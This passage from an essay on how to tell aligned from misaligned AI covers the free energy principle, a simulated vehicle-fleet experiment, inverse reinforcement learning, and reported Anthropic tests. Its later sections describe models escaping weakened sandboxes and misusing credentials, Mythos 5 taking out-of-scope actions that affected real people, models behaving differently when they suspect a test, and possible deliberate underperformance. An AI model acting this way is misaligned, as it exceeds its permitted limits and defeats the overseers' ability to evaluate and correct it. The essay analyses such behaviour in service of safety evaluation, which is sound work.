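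The paper also predicts that the drive to minimise surprise will make agents responsive to correction. But the fraudster's agent, like any hostile agent that judges retraining by its current preferences, would have a reason to avoid correction. The paper proposes experiments on abstract puzzles but reports no results, so its safety claims are untested.

### Gatekeepers for a fleet of cars

In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a simulated highway with 24 self-driving vehicles. Twelve were background traffic, and the other 12 could drive in either a "Hotshot" style, which tolerated tailgating and aggressive lane changes, or a more cautious "Defensive" style.

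Some of these 12 vehicles had a gatekeeper, a program that selected the vehicle's style. Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, to estimate the risk. It then replaced its estimate with the average for its neighbourhood. If the average rose above 2.2, the gatekeeper switched its vehicle to Defensive, and if the average later fell below 1.8, the gatekeeper switched back to Hotshot. The gap between the thresholds stopped vehicles from constantly changing style.

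Walters and colleagues compared four fleets, running each 1,200 times for up to 80 steps:

| Fleet | Result |
|---|---|
| All 12 always Hotshot | Fastest, but with many more crashes than the Defensive fleet |
| All 12 always Defensive | Fewest crashes, but slower |
| 4 with gatekeepers, 8 always Hotshot | Slightly but measurably fewer crashes than the Hotshot fleet |
| All 12 with gatekeepers | About as few crashes as the Defensive fleet for the first half of the run, then more; nearly as fast as the Hotshot fleet in the first half |

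The researchers also gave each fleet an overall loss, which combined speed, collisions and how defensively the vehicles drove. At around step 25, the fleet with 12 gatekeepers had a much lower loss than the Hotshot and Defensive fleets. For most of the run, only about 10 to 40 per cent of vehicles were driving defensively, so the gatekeepers seem to have chosen fairly well when caution was worthwhile.

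This is a real gain in safety, though measured only in a simple simulation. The values came from the loss function, and the researchers chose its target speed, crash penalty and other weights by judgement. Walters and colleagues point out that people who want fewer crashes can raise the penalty. Someone who wanted more crashes could turn the penalty into a reward, and the gatekeepers would then help cause them.

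The result is also hard to credit to the free energy principle. The full risk measure includes a term for uncertainty, but Walters and colleagues dropped it because the gatekeepers could observe everything relevant in the simulation. They acknowledge that what remained was identical to ordinary expected utility, with later steps counting for less. An engineer could therefore have built the same gatekeepers without the free energy principle. The uncertainty term might help when vehicles can't see everything, but the researchers leave testing this to future experiments.

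The experiment also doesn't show that shared beliefs produce shared goals. The gatekeepers pooled their risk estimates, but they all used the same loss function, so their goals agreed before they exchanged anything. None of the four fleets had gatekeepers that worked without pooling, so we can't tell how much pooling helped.

### Does everyone need the same model?

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* rejects the idea that people and AI systems should end up with the same model. It criticises the assumption that people who reason well from the same information will reach roughly the same conclusion. People notice different things and weigh errors differently, so one person may see a new policy as a safety risk while another sees a threat to civil rights. The paper argues that this variety helps a society detect mistakes that any single model would miss.

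It therefore defines the alignment of world models as "processability, not agreement". An AI would translate between people's models so that each person could use what the others had noticed, and would make clear what the translation had lost.

For example, suppose a shop has a camera that flags suspected thieves, and its two managers agree that 90 per cent of the people it flags are guilty. One manager thinks stopping an innocent customer is five times as bad as letting a thief go. For this manager, stopping a flagged person has an expected harm of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, against 0.9 for letting them go, so the shop should stop them. The other manager thinks stopping an innocent customer is 20 times as bad, which raises the expected harm of stopping someone to 2.0, so the shop should let them go.

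More data about the camera's accuracy wouldn't settle this unless it changed the 90 per cent figure substantially. An AI mediator could show the managers that they agree about the camera and disagree about how bad it is to stop an innocent person. That would probably improve their conversation, but they would still have to decide what to do about the customer at the door.

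## What evidence does separate aligned from misaligned systems?

Once people have decided how an AI should behave, they still have to find out whether a particular AI behaves that way. An observation helps only if aligned and misaligned systems would produce it with different probabilities. Checking that the AI conforms to the free energy principle does not help, because both kinds of system conform to it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

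Suppose an inspector thinks a new system is as likely to be aligned as misaligned, and has a test that 60 per cent of aligned systems and 20 per cent of misaligned ones pass. A pass triples the odds of alignment, raising the probability from 50 to 75 per cent. A failure halves the odds, lowering the probability to 33 per cent. Either result is useful evidence, even though two in five aligned systems fail the test.

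Test designers can easily consider only one of the two percentages. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some tests measure how often a model refuses to discuss suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score, although it gives a person in crisis no support and doesn't direct them to human help. A model that responds with care scores worse. On a test like this, a high score could lower the odds that a model is good for the people who use it.

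### Reading preferences off behaviour

Active inference might help an inspector find better evidence. The inspector could fit a generative model to an AI's behaviour, as psychiatric researchers do with patients, and check the preference distribution that best explains that behaviour for anything alarming. If the AI controls a hospital pump and gives the drug 88 per cent of the time, the fitted preference for "patient stable" is 0.9.

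That result depends on what the agent believes about the drug. A hostile agent with a preference of 0.1 that wrongly thinks the drug is harmful also gives it 88 per cent of the time. Both combinations of belief and preference predict the same acts, so we can't tell from the acts which combination the agent has.

Beliefs about being watched cause the same trouble. Suppose two AI assistants prepare a company's accounts. Each can do the work properly or cut corners, and somebody may or may not check. Their preferred probabilities are:

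| Assistant | Proper work | Corners cut, nobody notices | Corners cut, somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the work | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wants to get away with it | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.025 |

If both assistants are certain that somebody will check, each does the work properly about 90 per cent of the time (assuming equal ambiguity and choices made with probability proportional to e^−G). An inspector who announced a check of every page couldn't tell them apart, however long the inspection lasted. If both are certain that nobody will check, the first still works properly 90 per cent of the time, but the second does so only 23 per cent of the time.

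Other explanations also fit the 90 per cent. A third assistant would do proper work about 90 per cent of the time if it expected a check only half the time but was much more strongly averse to somebody noticing, giving that outcome a preferred probability of 0.00026 instead of 0.025.

### Why more watching isn't always enough

Ng and Russell (2000) studied a simple version of this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method assumes that an agent behaves optimally and knows how its actions change the world, then looks for reward functions that would explain its behaviour. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the candidates, such as favouring a reward function under which departing from the observed behaviour would greatly reduce the agent's reward.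 These rules are sensible, but they come from the researchers rather than from the agent's behaviour.

Watching the agent in more situations removes some of this ambiguity, as it would with the two assistants, but some remains however much behaviour we observe. People often act against their own interests, so anyone inferring what they want also has to infer their "planner", the procedure that turns what they want into what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone doesn't determine which combination of wants and planner produced it. The same acts fit an agent that pursues a goal perfectly, an agent that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst plan for achieving it, and an agent that wants nothing and has those habits.

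In the pump case, for example, if the agent that prefers an unstable patient used e^G instead of e^−G, it would favour the actions it scored worst and give the drug 88 per cent of the time, exactly like the benevolent agent.

The two explanations are about equally simple, because turning an agent into its opposite in this way takes only two minus signs. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore doesn't help an observer choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest available, while a true account of a person, including their biases, is probably more complicated. They conclude that an observer needs "normative" assumptions, for instance about which acts are mistakes, and can't get these from observation alone.

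One such assumption in active inference is that agents favour plans with low expected free energy. Engineers who built an agent to do this can check the assumption by reading the code. For a large neural network that learned its behaviour in some other way, the assumption needs evidence.

This is less of a problem for the inspector than it might seem, because an agent that wants patients to deteriorate does no harm if it acts against that wish in every situation. The dangerous cases are those where two explanations fit all the behaviour so far but predict different behaviour next. Fitting models to behaviour can help the inspector find the situations where those predictions differ. For the two assistants, that situation is a job that the assistant thinks nobody will check. A model from ordinary decision theory would identify the same job, so active inference is useful here but not required.

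### A test on which models differ

Anthropic runs tests of roughly this kind. AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and put login credentials or files outside it. The company then ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used the material outside:

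| Model | Used credentials or files from outside |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Suppose an inspector is equally likely to have Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.2 and runs one scenario picked at random. If the model uses the outside material, the odds are nearly 13 to 1 that it is Mythos 5. If it doesn't, the odds are only 1.6 to 1 that it is Mythos 5.2, because the older model also avoids the material more often than not. Ten scenarios in which the model never used the material would raise those odds to about 100 to 1, if the results were independent.

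An inability to escape probably doesn't explain the newer model's restraint. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding vulnerabilities in Firefox. Being better at finding vulnerabilities gave it more opportunities to exploit them.

Still, the figures show only that the two models behave differently. Calling one better aligned assumes that an agent should stay within the limits people set for it, even if that means leaving the task unfinished. The test's designers made that assumption, and most users would probably agree with it.

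The researchers also had to decide what counts as a violation. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that separates reaching outside the sandbox from misusing what is there. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, "misuse" means doing something that any reasonable reading of the task would forbid. Four recent models looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Mythos 5.1 misused what it found in 12.7 per cent and Mythos 5 in 25.8 per cent. If looking outside also counted as a violation, the four recent models would do much worse on the test.

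Siren also helps separate beliefs from preferences. In a typical case of misuse, the agent runs a command with a credential it found outside its sandbox, convinced that its task allows this. It might be wrong about the rules, or it might care more about finishing the task than about following them. Clubic reports that when the researchers added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions, the models went outside it 68 to 96 per cent less often. For the recent models, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less, which suggests that they had mostly misjudged what they were allowed to do. Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, which ignorance of the rules doesn't explain well. The comparison is imperfect, because a list of rules may also lead a model to think that somebody will check.

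### Models that suspect a test

An assistant that behaves well only when it expects a check is a practical worry, because models often suspect that they are being tested. In Siren, the four recent models, which behaved better, also raised this possibility more often, in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, against 29 and 36 per cent for the two older models. According to Clubic, the researchers don't know whether the caution came from suspicion or from training.

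A test can stop separating aligned from misaligned systems even if misaligned systems recognise it only some of the time. Suppose 60 per cent of aligned systems and 20 per cent of misaligned systems pass a test. If misaligned systems start to recognise the test half of the time, and always pass when they do, their pass rate rises to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 per cent, the same as for aligned systems. The likelihood ratio is then 1, however many scenarios the inspector runs.

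Researchers can examine a model's internal states as well as what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. The judge gave a score of 6 or higher to 43 per cent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

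cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or in which direction. The objection seems right, and the direction isn't obvious. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O’Rahilly says that other Anthropic experiments gave an unexpected result: Claude may keep to its limits *better* when it takes a situation as real. If that holds generally, tests make Claude look worse than it is. An inspector who knew how the same model behaved with and without suspicion could correct for the difference.

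Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The safeguards against misuse for hacking were off, and the figure doesn't cover newer models. But the incident makes it harder to dismiss Mythos 5's sandbox results as behaviour that occurs only in staged tests.

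### Did the models learn values or learn the test?

Anthropic gave its newer models extra training in keeping to the rules when they work on their own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that O'Rahilly thinks this could be a main reason for the improvement on Siren. The training may have taught the models to respect limits in general, which would be good news. But training on situations that resemble a test can also teach a model to pass the test without changing its behavior elsewhere. More misaligned systems would then pass, so passing would be weaker evidence of alignment.

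Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. They measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, and used separate audits to check whether any improvement carried over beyond those dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior in the test dilemmas but did not improve the audit results.

Another kind of training taught the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

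The adviser's result is better evidence of a change in values than the result of training on the test. Memorising the right answers to familiar dilemmas would not explain why the model improved after practising on other people's problems. But the near-zero figure comes from a single test with fictional dilemmas. A model that gives excellent advice and behaves well in such stories might still act differently in an unfamiliar, high-stakes situation.

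The training worked because of its content. Somebody decided what good advice was, what the constitution should contain and which AIs in the stories behaved well. The free energy principle doesn't explain why one kind of training generalized and another didn't, since it would apply equally to models trained either way.

### How much can a safety report establish?

No single test is enough for a decision about a powerful AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of evidence to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training the current models received, and tests of their alignment. The report rightly treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate case, because an assistant that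 wanted to avoid being caught could pass every test it recognised.

The report lists test awareness among its limitations and says it may be more common than Anthropic believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* highlights a related warning that a model could do badly in a test on purpose, either to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. A poor score on a test of dangerous abilities could therefore mean that the model lacks them or that it is hiding them.

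METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That is a reason to worry less about today's models, but it isn't evidence that they are aligned, since a hostile model too weak to cause a catastrophe would also pose a low risk.

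The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, which is again a doubt about the likelihood ratio. Suppose such a report would find low risk 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low and 80 per cent of the time if it were high. That finding would multiply the odds of low risk by only about 1.2.

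Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

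The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also has to be reassessed for every new model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes how Anthropic updated its argument for Mythos 5.2 by listing what had changed. The new model was better at acting covertly, and its greater capabilities made alignment tests weaker evidence. Anthropic kept its conclusion because it judged the remaining grounds sufficient. Mowshowitz agrees for now, but fears that dismissing each small change could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being credible. A risk that grew by 30 per cent with each release would look much the same from one model to the next, but after eight releases it would be about eight times as high.
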